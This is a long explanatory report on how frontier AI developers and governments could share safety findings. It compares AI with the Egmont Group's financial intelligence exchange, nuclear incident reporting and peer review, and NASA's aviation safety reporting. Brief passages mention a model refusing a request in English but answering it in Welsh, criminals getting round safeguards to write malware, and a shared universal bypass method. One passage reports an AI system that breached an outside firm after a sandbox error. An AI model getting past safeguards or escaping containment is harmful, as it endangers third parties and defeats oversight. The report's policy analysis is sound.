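# International bodies for sharing AI safety findings among frontier developers and governments

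## What a safety finding is, who could receive it and why companies hold it back

AI safety findings are results about how AI models fail or cause harm, which the companies that build the models and the governments that oversee them can share with one another. This sharing mainly concerns frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as those no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. When one developer finds a weakness in its model, its competitors' models may have the same weakness without the competitors knowing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares this to ordinary software, where one bug can exist in many products and several parties have to act to remove it.

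In 2023 leading developers accepted in principle that such results should be shared. They promised the White House to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards (quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). With that wording, they did not commit to a date, a channel or a recipient. Finance, nuclear power and aviation have international networks through which competitors or governments share confidential information, and it is an open question whether a similar body could do the same for AI.

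### Where findings come from

A safety finding is a result about how a model can fail or cause harm. It can come from an audit, a red-team test, an evaluation or an incident, and its source affects how much a recipient can do with it.

In an audit, someone independent of the team responsible for a developer's models or safety practices examines them. Brundage and colleagues argue for a demanding version, in which outside auditors get deep access to non-public information, check the company's claims and measure its practices against standards. An auditor might find, for example, that a company monitors its customers' use of a model for hacking attempts, as it says publicly, but not its own engineers' use.

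In a red-team test, people or programs try to make a model fail or misbehave. They might discover that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Welsh. Unlike a fixed test, a red team can adapt its attacks to the system. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, and that results depend on who is on the team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. A recipient therefore needs to know how the testers worked as well as what they found.

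Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, including red-teaming. In everyday use, the word means a set of tasks that produces a score. For example, a model might complete 40 of 100 hacking exercises without human help. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American government institutes that test models before release have already found safety issues that the developers then fixed. Those findings went to the company that owned the model, which is much easier than getting them to its competitors.

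*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common system of flaw reports, defines an incident as a real-world event that has led to harm, loss or a breach of policy. It uses "hazard" for conditions that may lead to an incident but have not yet done so. The OECD's *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition*, written to prepare a definition that different countries could use, likewise treats incidents as risks that have materialised. In August 2026, NPR reported that a Meta AI system had breached an outside firm during a security test, after an error in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it (cited in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). In such a case, the safety finding is the cause of the incident, because another company's sandbox may have the same fault.

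### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, published *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* in May 2026. The brief distinguishes between the three terms in its title, which people often use interchangeably.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, in anticipation of future risks | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
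| Direction | Many ways, among all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Parties | Companies, researchers, governments | The company and a regulator or oversight body | The developer's own teams, affected parties, outside specialists |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

One event can lead to response, reporting and sharing. Suppose a company learns that criminals got around its model's safeguards and used it to write malicious software. Its security staff close the accounts and repair the safeguards, which is response. If the harm passes a legal threshold, its lawyers notify the authority named in the law, which is reporting. Someone may then tell other developers how the criminals did it. This is sharing, and usually no law requires it.

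It is harder to decide whether reporting near misses should be mandatory. The Frontier Model Forum would leave most of them to voluntary channels, because it argues that broad reporting duties bury serious cases and discourage companies from volunteering early warnings. It also warns that companies would share less if sharing triggered a duty to report. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in narrow duties, but the warning is still plausible. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a governance index, takes a different approach and includes coverage of near misses in its criteria for reporting law.

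### Three kinds of body

A network of national authorities links government offices that each keep their own powers and follow their own country's laws. One already exists for AI, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. An AI safety institute is a government office that tests advanced models or develops ways to test them. A company's finding can enter such a network only through an office that already has it and may legally share it.

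A club of companies is made up of the developers themselves. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A club's members have first-hand access to the findings and can set their own terms of admission. But the club has no power over companies that don't join, and because its members compete with one another, competition law applies to their cooperation.

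States create a treaty organisation by formal agreement and accept duties towards it, as they did with the International Atomic Energy Agency. An organisation for AI findings could oblige governments to collect them and send them on, but each government would still need a domestic law to obtain them from its companies. Treaties also take years to negotiate, and time matters more here than in most fields. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the think tank RAND, the AI security company Irregular and others, points out that a vulnerability discovered today may be irrelevant within months, as models and the ways people use them change.

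Any of these bodies could work through an intermediary, a third party that receives findings, removes identifying or commercial details and passes on the rest.

### Three test cases

How well a body would work depends on what it has to carry. Three exchanges, A, B and C, cover much of the range.

In exchange A, a developer sends others a method that defeats several companies' safeguards, with the company names removed. Longpre and colleagues call such a weakness a universal flaw. Currently, an outside researcher who finds one has to notify each affected developer separately, on forms that require different information. The recipients in exchange A can test the method on their own models immediately, and they learn almost nothing about anyone's business. But the message contains a working attack that anyone who intercepts it can use.

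In exchange B, a developer shares the dangerous-capability scores of a model it has not yet released. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed that whoever finds such a capability report it to a coordinator, who would alert defenders, the government agencies and companies able to prepare countermeasures. This would give defenders as much time as possible before the public, including any attackers, learned of the capability. The exchange is valuable to a government only for this early warning. A competitor that sees the same scores also learns how strong the developer's next product will be.

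In exchange C, a developer tells others that it plans to release a model on a certain date if it can fix a safety fault first. The fault is a safety finding, but the date is competitively sensitive information, meaning facts about prices, costs, output, product plans or release dates that could help rivals coordinate. A competitor does not need the date to check its own model for the fault, and knowing the date would let it slow down or speed up its own launch in response. A government that has to prepare for the release may have a better reason to ask for the date.

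### Why withholding pays

In an example with invented numbers, four firms each hold one finding worth 10 to its owner. A firm that shares its finding loses 2 in staff time and lost advantage, and each of its three rivals gains 6. If all four share, each firm ends up with 26 (its own 10, plus 18 from its rivals, minus 2), compared with 10 if none of them share.

Suppose *k* of a firm's rivals share their findings. The firm ends with 10 + 6*k* − 2 if it shares too, and 10 + 6*k* if it keeps quiet but still receives theirs. It therefore ends with 2 more by keeping quiet, however many rivals share.

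| Rivals that share (*k*) | Firm shares | Firm withholds but still receives | Firm withholds and receives nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 22 | 10 |
| 3 | 26 | 28 | 10 |

If its three rivals share their findings, a firm gets 28 by staying silent and 26 by sharing. But all four firms have the same incentive, and if they all stay silent, each gets 10 instead of the 26 it would get if they all shared. This is a collective action problem, because everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it would gain by defecting. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues that uses the term for competition between AI companies that cut corners on safety.

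The last column of the table shows the payoffs when a firm that contributes nothing receives nothing. If its three rivals share, a firm gets 26 by sharing and 10 by withholding. Sharing would remain the better choice until the owner's loss from sharing reached 18, the value of what the rivals send. Without exclusion, any loss above zero is enough to stop a firm that considers only its own payoff from sharing.

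Exclusion has limits. In the top row of the same table, a firm that shares alone gets 8 and a firm that waits gets 10, so no firm gains by going first, and at least two have to start together. Unless somebody judges the quality of contributions, a firm could also gain entry with a trivial finding and withhold its serious ones. The table leaves out the effects on the public. If a firm is shut out of exchange A, its model keeps the flaw that everyone else has fixed, and its users bear the consequences. Brundage and colleagues have a similar worry about audits that only some companies undergo, where responsible developers bear the cost and the weakest ones still expose the public to risk.

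Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. They found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even where the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. They mostly compared forms and stated policies, so they could have missed private exchanges between companies. Gekker and colleagues write that failures discovered by one organisation often remain unknown to others until they recur. This is expert judgement, and they don't estimate how often it happens. The industry, government and civil society leaders they consulted ranked information and incident sharing second in importance among all AI security priorities. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells red-team tests and audits to AI companies, though the interest they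 declare is more in demand for testing than in a channel for sharing the results.

### Other reasons for silence

The example uses a cost of 2 for convenience. For some findings, the real cost to the owner could be so much higher that the owner would not share them even under threat of exclusion.

The most obvious reason is legal exposure, because a written finding can later serve as proof that the company knew of a danger. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, lists fear of reprisals from regulators, uncertainty about liability and privacy, laws that differ between countries, and the risk of breaking antitrust law by sharing incident data. Felstead adds that fear of an antitrust case may deter companies even when it has little basis. Experts at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours,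 which legally protect those who disclose, because without them companies may have strong reasons to suppress information that others need.

Concern for reputation is almost as strong a reason for companies to hold findings back. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may be reluctant to release stress test results that point to inadequate safeguards or weak internal practice. Removing the company's name helps, but with so few frontier developers, a detailed description may still identify the source.

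Trade secrets are harder to remove, because a useful account of a failure often describes how the company trained, monitored or secured the model. In exchange B, the scores are both the trade secret and the finding, so removing them would leave nothing to send. Gekker and colleagues also name contracts as an obstacle, alongside antitrust and liability.

The danger of spreading a harmful method differs from all of these because even a company with no selfish motive would have to weigh it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* mentions safety material that is too sensitive to publish because of the information hazard, the risk that the knowledge itself helps someone do harm. Storing findings centrally adds to the danger, since a collection of unrepaired flaws is a target for attackers. Longpre and colleagues concede this, and they designed their own system to keep no copies by default.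 These risks justify choosing recipients carefully, but they are a weak reason for telling nobody. The participants in the risk-modelling workshop favoured sharing general lessons widely and detailed scenarios only with trusted technical bodies. In exchange A, every developer might learn which type of safeguard fails, while only the teams that have to repair it would receive the working attack.

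## The Egmont Group: financial intelligence units exchanging confidential cases

The Egmont Group is a worldwide network of government offices that exchange confidential information about suspected money laundering and terrorist financing. It is the same kind of body as the Network for AI, but it has had three decades to develop rules for handling other countries' secrets.

### How a bank's suspicion reaches the authorities

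Each member of the group is a financial intelligence unit, a national office that receives reports of suspicious transactions, analyses them and passes the results to police, prosecutors or other authorities. The definition comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. According to the Egmont Group's website, the FATF's Recommendation 20 requires banks to report promptly when they suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that money comes from crime or is related to terrorism.

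Suppose a Norwegian bank notices a small consultancy receiving €400,000 from a company in Portugal and withdrawing nearly all of it in cash within a day. Without having to prove a crime, the bank sends a suspicious-transaction report to Norway's financial intelligence unit. The unit's analysts compare it with other reports, company registers and police records, and can ask the bank for more information. If the suspicion holds up, the unit sends its analysis to investigators.

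The Egmont Group's Charter (2025) distinguishes this operational analysis, which follows particular people and payments, from strategic analysis, which looks for trends and methods across many cases. Both produce intelligence rather than evidence. In Colombia, for example, the unit's reports have no value as proof in a criminal trial, according to its annual report, *Informe de gestión 2026* (UIAF, 2026). Investigators use them as leads and have to collect the proof themselves.

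Norway's unit can't see who owns the Portuguese company or where its money came from. It needs that information from its counterpart in Portugal, and both countries belong to the Egmont Group.

### An agreement between offices

Some of these units first met on 9 June 1995 and set up the group as an informal forum. They did not adopt a charter until 2007. The present Charter dates from 2013, and the members last revised it in November 2025.

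The Charter is an agreement between the units themselves, not a treaty between states. Members accept it as binding, but the group can enforce it only by withdrawing the benefits of membership. The heads of the units govern the group by consensus, but members do not each have a veto, because the chair can rule that the group has dealt with an objection and move on.

A secretariat runs the group's encrypted communication system, the Egmont Secure Web, and supports its meetings and training. Members fund the secretariat through annual contributions based mostly on the size of their economies. Colombia's is 50,000 dollars a year, according to Caracol Radio's *Colombia cumplió requisitos para reingresar a Grupo Egmont y compartir inteligencia financiera* (2026). Banks can't join, and even observers must be governmental or intergovernmental organisations, but the group can invite private firms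 to particular meetings.

The Egmont Group had 177 members in September 2024. It reached 181 in July 2025, when it admitted the units of Mozambique, The Gambia, Equatorial Guinea and Sierra Leone, according to the EAG (2025), a regional body against money laundering. The group's website gives 182, while Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange* gives 186.

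Admission is deliberately slow. To be eligible, a unit must be fully operational and both willing and legally able to exchange information with every other member. The Egmont Group describes an eight-step procedure that begins with a formal application and copies of the country's laws in English. Existing members then volunteer as sponsors. They advise the applicant for as long as necessary, visit its offices and write a report, which the applicant never sees, on whether it meets the criteria. A working group must discuss the application at two separate sessions before the heads of the member units can vote to admit the applicant. The secretariat connects a new member to the Secure Web only after that member has committed to the Charter in writing.

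### A request from Norway to Portugal

The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025), which are also binding, set the rules for exchanging cases. Norway's unit would send its request over the Secure Web or another channel that is at least as secure. It has to describe the case, explain the link with Portugal, give its reason for asking and, as far as possible, say how it will use the answer. It should ask only for what the case needs. If it asked for ten years of bank records, for instance, it would have to justify the long period. Norway also can't send the same request to thirty units in the hope that one of them knows something, unless it can explain to each unit how that unit's country is connected with the case. In a brochure for its members, the Egmont Group (2025) warns against such "fishing expeditions".

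Portugal's unit then searches on Norway's behalf. It should be able to share anything it could obtain for a case of its own, which may include records it first has to request from a Portuguese bank. The Principles encourage it to send at least a partial, interim or negative reply within 30 business days. If Norway marks the request as urgent and explains why, Portugal should do its best to meet the deadline Norway proposes.

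Portugal can't refuse Norway's request merely because the case also involves tax, because Portuguese banks have a duty of secrecy, or because one country's unit is part of the police and the other's is part of a finance ministry. It also can't refuse merely because its own police are already investigating, unless answering would impede that investigation. Portugal may refuse if Norway can't protect the information, but it has to explain any refusal.

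It may also refuse if Norway has repeatedly failed to cooperate. Reciprocity is then a form of exclusion, as in the earlier example of four firms, except that each member decides for itself whether to exclude a particular partner. A unit that never answers Portugal can still get help from Spain, so the penalty grows only as more partners refuse to help.

Units can also send information without being asked. If Portugal's unit had noticed the payments first, it could have warned Norway's unit, which would not have had to reply. If such a warning leads to a successful investigation or prosecution, the recipient should try to tell the sender how useful it was.

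### Who controls the answer

Under originator control, a recipient needs the supplier's consent before passing information on or using it for a new purpose. Portugal's reply to Norway should therefore state who may see the information and what they may do with it.

| What Norway's unit wants to do | What it needs from Portugal's unit |
|---|---|
| Analyse the case itself | Nothing further |
| Give the information to the prosecutor it named in its request | Consent, which it may assume unless Portugal expressly refuses |
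| Give it to a tax office that it did not name | New permission, in advance |
| Let the prosecutor use it in court, when Portugal agreed only to its use as a lead | New permission, in advance |
| Publish it | New permission, in advance |

The second row shows how the group keeps originator control from blocking every case. A unit should give consent promptly and as widely as it can. It may refuse only on limited grounds, such as when disclosure could harm a criminal investigation, would be clearly disproportionate to someone's legitimate interests or would conflict with basic principles of national law. The heads revised this rule in May 2022, after a project on obstacles to information exchange. Silence now counts as agreement, but only for the authorities named in the request, so a unit has good reason to consider who will need the information before it asks.

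The recipient also has to apply the condition in its computer systems. In some countries the police can search the unit's database directly. If Norway's police could do this, Norway's unit would have to store Portugal's answer so that only people covered by Portugal's consent could open it.

In principle, these rules let a unit share confidential information without giving up control of it. But Portugal's unit can't inspect Norway's files, and it may not learn of a breach unless the information appears somewhere it shouldn't. In 2024, confidential information was disclosed on national television in breach of the rules.

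### Colombia loses the channel

On 27 August 2024, Colombia's financial intelligence unit, the UIAF, received a letter from its Israeli counterpart about a payment to NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes the Pegasus spyware. Caracol Radio reported that the UIAF asked that same day for permission to pass the letter on and was told that only the public prosecutor could have it. W Radio's *Egmont Group confirma suspensión de Colombia* (2024) reports that the UIAF nonetheless gave the letter to President Gustavo Petro, whom the unit's director described as the country's highest military authority.

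On 4 September, Petro read the confidential report out in a televised address. It suggested that the previous government had bought Pegasus in 2021 for 11 million dollars in cash. Petro claimed that this government had used the spyware against activists, left-wing parties and himself. Its former officials denied this. He later called Colombia's suspension "the price of truth", according to ABC News' *Anti-money laundering group suspends Colombia after President Petro declassifies confidential report*.

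The group's leadership cut off the UIAF nine days after the broadcast, according to Infobae's *Colombia vuelve al Grupo Egmont y recupera acceso a la red global* (2026). On 23 September, the group's chair announced that the heads had confirmed the decision (Franków-Jaśkiewicz, 2024, *Statement by the Chair of the Egmont Group on FIU Colombia*). This order of events fits the emergency power in the current Charter, which lets the chair disconnect a member that poses a security threat and then ask the heads to confirm the decision. Waiting for a full meeting would have left other members' information exposed.

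The group suspended Colombia's access but not its membership. The suspension made cooperation harder but did not isolate the country. The UIAF still sent staff to Egmont meetings in Tanzania in early 2026, and it exchanged case information with the FBI in June.

To be readmitted, Colombia had to carry out an action plan on confidentiality. Caracol Radio's *Colombia busca volver al Grupo Egmont con reglas vía decreto tras suspensión* (2026) reported that the government conceded in a draft decree that its rules on authorised recipients and prior consent had gaps. The final version, the Ministerio de Hacienda y Crédito Público's *Decreto 435 de 2026* (2026), wrote originator control into national law in April. The UIAF may now give foreign information only to the recipient the sender has approved. If it believes national security or human rights require a wider release, it has to ask the sender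 and wait for an answer. Under this rule, it would have needed Israel's consent to give the Israeli letter to the president.

The group's leadership approved Colombia's action plan in May 2026, and confirmation that the suspension would end came in August, according to Semana's *Colombia recuperó el acceso al intercambio de datos del Grupo Egmont* (2026). The UIAF announced on 20 October that it had regained access, just over two years after losing it.

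Colombia also had a new president by then, and Alberto Lozano, who ran the UIAF from 2003 to 2006, thinks this mattered more than the decree. In Blu Radio's *Claves del regreso al Grupo Egmont*, he describes a virtual meeting, all but chaired by the United States, where the message was that a new government meant a fresh start. Lozano left the unit twenty years ago, so his account is probably second-hand. The timing fits his explanation, but it would also fit if the group had spent the summer checking whether Colombia had kept its promises. Both may be true, since a partner that has seen a president override the rules has reason to care who holds the office.

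### Independence and the slower route to sanctions

The Colombian case shows why the group cares so much about independence. If a president or minister can order a unit to hand over its files, the unit can't keep a promise of confidentiality, however honest its staff are. The Egmont Group now lists 18 requirements in an appendix to its Charter. A unit must decide for itself which requests to answer and who receives its analysis. If it is part of a larger agency, it needs its own servers and premises. Existing members have until November 2028 to comply with the revised Charter.

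Independence also protects people inside the country. The Egmont Group's chair issued a statement responding to allegations that some units had used their powers to restrict or coerce critics of their governments. A unit that did this could misuse information from abroad in the same way.

The group handles most breaches through a slower procedure, updated in June 2026 (Egmont Group, 2026). It can begin with a formal complaint from another member, a change in the unit's powers or structure, poor results in an FATF evaluation, or a failure to meet administrative duties such as paying the annual contribution. Except in administrative cases, the group then sorts problems by risk. It offers training and advice for less serious problems and demands an action plan for those that endanger the exchange of information. The heads impose sanctions only if this fails.

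Russia's unit seems to have lost its access after a long technical process, during which the group warned Russian officials that this could happen, according to Comsure's *Egmont Group Suspends Russia Over War in Ukraine*. The headline attributes the suspension to the war, but the article says the immediate cause was unclear.

### What the exchanges achieve

The FATF and its regional partners regularly evaluate how well countries fight money laundering. A low or moderate effectiveness rating, the bottom two of four levels, for either international cooperation or the use of financial intelligence can trigger the Egmont Group's compliance procedure. The group always treats poor effectiveness as a reason for support, so a unit that is only slow or unhelpful can expect training. But a unit that leaks confidential information may lose access to the exchange channel within days.

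These ratings are expert judgements about whole countries, made years apart. Colombia's next evaluation is due in August 2028, almost four years after its suspension began. The ratings are a poor way to find out whether a particular request got a quick and useful answer.

The group's rules don't make this much easier to find out. The group only encourages units to meet the 30-day target, and the Principles do not require them to publish how often they do. If asked, a unit that received help should, where possible, tell the unit that provided it what resulted, but it does not have to tell the public. To judge how well the system performs, an evaluator would need three figures from the units' case files: the share of requests answered on time, the share of answers that investigators used, and the share that led to a conviction or the recovery of money.

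The units mostly publish records of their activity. In the first half of 2026, without access to the Secure Web, Colombia's UIAF selected 1,443 suspicious-transaction reports for reading and produced 121 intelligence reports, 52 of them to support judicial investigations. Foreign help might have made some of those reports better or quicker, but a unit can produce many reports with or without the network, so their number is little evidence of what the network adds. Security analysts told the Associated Press in 2024 that the suspension would weaken Colombia's ability to detect drug money. This prediction is plausible, but it came without an estimate of the size of the effect.

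It is even harder to show that laundering fell, because criminals hide the total and better detection can raise the number of recorded cases even while the crime declines. The Charter states the members' conviction that cooperation contributes to the global fight against laundering, but it also acknowledges that legal restrictions and differences between units still obstruct some exchanges. According to Money Laundering Bulletin, the group is now preparing a strategy that could make exchange more systematic, which suggests that exchange is still uneven.

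There is better evidence that governments value the network. New members go through a long admission procedure and pay every year. Colombia changed its national rules to regain access. Prestige is part of the attraction, since the UIAF's director called the restored access a worldwide seal of guarantee. But over 180 units, many from countries that distrust one another, have agreed to send each other confidential cases on these terms.

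### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Some of this could work for AI safety findings with little change. A sender could name the permitted recipients and uses, and a body could cut off a member that broke those conditions. The six-week target would be too slow for a working attack on several companies' models, although a member can send a warning without waiting for a request.

The larger difference is that a bank reports suspicions about its customers, while a frontier developer that shares a safety finding reports on itself, usually without any legal duty to do so. A bank may worry that a report will expose its own poor controls, but the law requires it to report. The Egmont Group never had to get companies to report on themselves voluntarily, because national laws already required banks to give the information to their governments before the units exchanged it.

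The recipients also differ. The banks' information goes to governments, which don't compete with banks for customers. Norway's bank doesn't see what Portugal's bank reported, and neither bank needs to. But a finding about a flaw that several AI models share has to reach the owner's competitors. Originator control could forbid them to use it for anything but repairs. Even so, a competitor can't forget the unreleased model's scores from exchange B when it plans its next product, and the owner would have great difficulty proving that the competitor had used them.

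## Nuclear power and aviation: operators pooling reports of failures

Nuclear plant operators and airlines regularly report their own failures, and the reports reach other companies in the same industry. This makes the two industries a closer model for sharing AI safety findings than finance is.

### How nuclear regulators warn one another

In 1978 the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency set up a system for countries to exchange information about safety-related events at nuclear power plants. OECD countries formally approved it in 1981, and in 1983 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened it to all its members with nuclear power programmes. This history comes from the two agencies' *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020). The system is now called the International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS). Thirty-seven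 countries participated in 2022, according to the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*.

The IRS was created because a fault that appears in one country's plants may also exist in another's. It began a year before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, so it wasn't a response to that accident.

Suppose an emergency diesel generator, which supplies a plant's safety systems when outside power fails, breaks down during a test in Spain because of a badly made replacement part. Spain's national co-ordinator decides whether the event is of international interest. If the news is urgent, the co-ordinator can send a short preliminary report within a month. The main report comes later and describes the plant and the event, analyses the causes and the danger, and explains the operator's response. The database emails its users, and an engineer in South Korea can check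 whether the storeroom there holds the same part. The example is realistic, since Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA reviewers found that countries were still reporting faulty generator parts between 2015 and 2017, mostly for older models.

IRS users work for regulators, plant operators, equipment vendors and research bodies, and they get passwords according to their need to know. The general public can't read the reports. The two agencies say this restriction encourages openness among experts. For the public, they developed a separate scale in 1990 that rates how serious a nuclear event is. Because the IRS protects plants mainly by limiting who can read the reports, the reports can keep their technical detail.

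Reporting is voluntary. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty, obliges countries to take steps to share important experience through existing channels, but a co-ordinator still chooses which events to report. Countries filed a record 231 reports in 1985 and have more recently filed about 80 a year, slightly more than two per country. The database held over 4,300 reports by the time of the 2020 review.

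The decline could reflect co-ordinators becoming more selective or having less time, so it is not reliable evidence that plants are safer. The agencies themselves warn against using the counts this way. Representatives of 23 countries attended the co-ordinators' meeting near Paris in autumn 2025 and gave more than 20 presentations on recent events, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Discussing incident reporting systems*.

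### Operators who inspect one another

The plant operators have their own channel, which began in the United States. After Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for its members and inspect their plants. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led operators elsewhere to form the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). They set it up in Moscow on 15 May 1989 and modelled many of its programmes on INPO's, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*.

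WANO's main tool is the peer review. A team of experts from other companies' plants visits a station, watches the staff work and tells the managers what they should improve. The first team went to the Paks plant in Hungary in 1992. WANO now has more than 125 members, who run over 460 reactors. The IAEA describes membership as universal among nuclear operators and gives WANO's long-term goal as reviewing every reactor at least once in six years. WANO has since begun to supplement these large, infrequent visits with more regular contact, as its outgoing chairman Tom Mitchell explained in World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*.

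The reviews are confidential. Mitchell thinks WANO works best when operators can have "really open, direct, conversations with each other". His successor, José Gago, considers confidentiality the basis of the association.

According to WANO's own history, operators concluded after Chernobyl that an accident at one plant affected all of them, which gives each a reason to help its competitors. In the earlier example of four firms, a firm that shared a finding lost 2 and got nothing back unless others shared too. Suppose now that an accident at one firm makes each of the others lose 100, because frightened governments close their plants as well, and that sharing a finding lowers the chance of an accident among the rivals by 3 percentage points. Sharing then saves the firm 3 on average, more than the 2 it loses, so it gains even if no rival shares in return. If an accident made the others lose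 only 50, the expected saving would be 1.5, and the firm would again do better to keep quiet.

### What happens to a weak operator

The IRS collects and shares reports, so it puts almost no direct pressure on a badly run plant. Only the plant's national regulator can order repairs.

INPO puts more pressure on its members. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes its influence to harsh but private peer reviews and the involvement of top executives, rather than to fines or public embarrassment. Michael Morris, who then chaired the utility American Electric Power, called the participation of chief executives the key to INPO's success. A chief executive can replace a plant manager or pay for new equipment, and may not want the other executives to see their plant as a danger. According to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) document, American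 utilities also committed to INPO's performance standards and gave it authority to press individual members to change.

WANO has no regulatory powers or direct ties to governments, so it depends on managers to take criticism seriously. WANO's *Peer review a potent catalyst for change* describes how managers did so at a plant belonging to the Japanese utility Kansai. After a review, senior managers went to watch work in the field and shared the results with one another. The plant began regular self-assessments of fire protection and of its measures to keep stray objects out of equipment, and the company's head office brought in advice from qualified reviewers. WANO noted significant improvement. However, WANO chose this example for its own website, where it would be unlikely to feature a plant that ignored its reviewers.

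A club of operators may also serve its largest members. Devanney, a critic of the American nuclear industry, argues that big utilities control INPO and have little desire for new competitors. He also claims that a plant's INPO dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium. In Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's leadership presents the institute as a help to new entrants. WANO has created membership categories for newcomers and reviews plants before they start up. This evidence suggests that neither organisation simply shuts newcomers out, but it doesn't settle whether the standards cost a small company more than they need to. A club of frontier developers that set safety standards would face the same suspicion of favouring its largest members.

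### Warnings without repairs

In October 2012, TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi plant, admitted that it had played down the danger of a tsunami. It had known before March 2011 that the plant's defences against natural disasters were insufficient, according to Yahoo News' *Fukushima operator admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012), but did not act because it feared the political, financial and reputational consequences. In particular, it worried that it would have to shut the plant until it had improved the defences.

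WANO had existed for more than twenty years by then, and the leaders of every commercial nuclear operator had helped found it. TEPCO was a member but still had not built a higher wall. WANO's reviews are confidential, so outsiders can't easily check whether visiting experts had ever warned about the danger. After the accident, WANO set up a commission of 14 chief executives and senior managers from 12 countries, and some of the commission's proposals concerned WANO's own structure.

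Less dramatic failures appear in the IRS. Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA reviewers noticed that some events from 2015 to 2017 resembled ones that countries had reported in earlier years, and concluded that operators had not always applied the earlier lessons effectively. Plants repeated these mistakes even though the earlier reports were available to anyone with a password to the system.

The evidence that the nuclear networks improved safety is weak. Claims Journal reports that American reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time a year after Three Mile Island and over 90 per cent in the three years before 2010. INPO may have contributed, since a plant with fewer faults shuts down less often. But utilities earn money whenever a reactor runs, so they had reasons to raise this figure without INPO. The figure also measures reliability more directly than safety, since a reactor with a weak sea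 wall can run without interruption for years.

### Why American pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia through cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet before the point where that height was safe. The aircraft hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board.

Investigators found that a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and had narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

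The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to collect such warnings, but it could punish pilots for the mistakes they described. The FAA recognised that this would discourage trust in the programme, according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. So it paid NASA, which cannot discipline pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened on 15 April 1976.

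According to a NASA presentation (2021), a federal rule restricts the FAA's use of these reports, and of information derived from them, for disciplinary action. The protection does not extend to accidents or crimes. The FAA can also still act on evidence it obtained elsewhere, such as a radar recording showing that a pilot flew too low.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month from pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics when it opened, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now often receives more than 10,000 a month, and the total has passed 2.3 million. In February 2026 it received 8,846, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots.

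As with nuclear reports, these totals are a poor measure of danger. Intake fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 because the pandemic grounded flights. The growth since 1976 is better evidence of aviation workers' trust in the system than of danger. They would probably have stopped reporting if their reports had regularly led to punishment.

### From a distracted pilot to a rule for every airline

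Suppose a co-pilot misses the altitude at which her descending aircraft should level off while she is answering a question from the cabin about connecting flights. The captain notices and corrects the error. Nobody is hurt, so accident investigators never hear of it, but the co-pilot reports it to NASA.

An analyst who knows that part of aviation reads the report and removes whatever could reveal who wrote it. The descent, the interruption and the missed altitude stay in because they matter for safety. If a hazard seems to need correction, NASA sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to correct it, which then decides whether to act. NASA issued 36 alerts in February 2026, about one for every 250 reports it received that month, and has issued over 8,150 since 1976.

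The most useful reports also go into a public database, where researchers can find similar ones. When crews on many flights report the same distraction, it suggests a problem with how airlines organise work in the cockpit rather than a personal lapse. Other reports appear in NASA's monthly newsletter, which is read over 1.5 million times a year.

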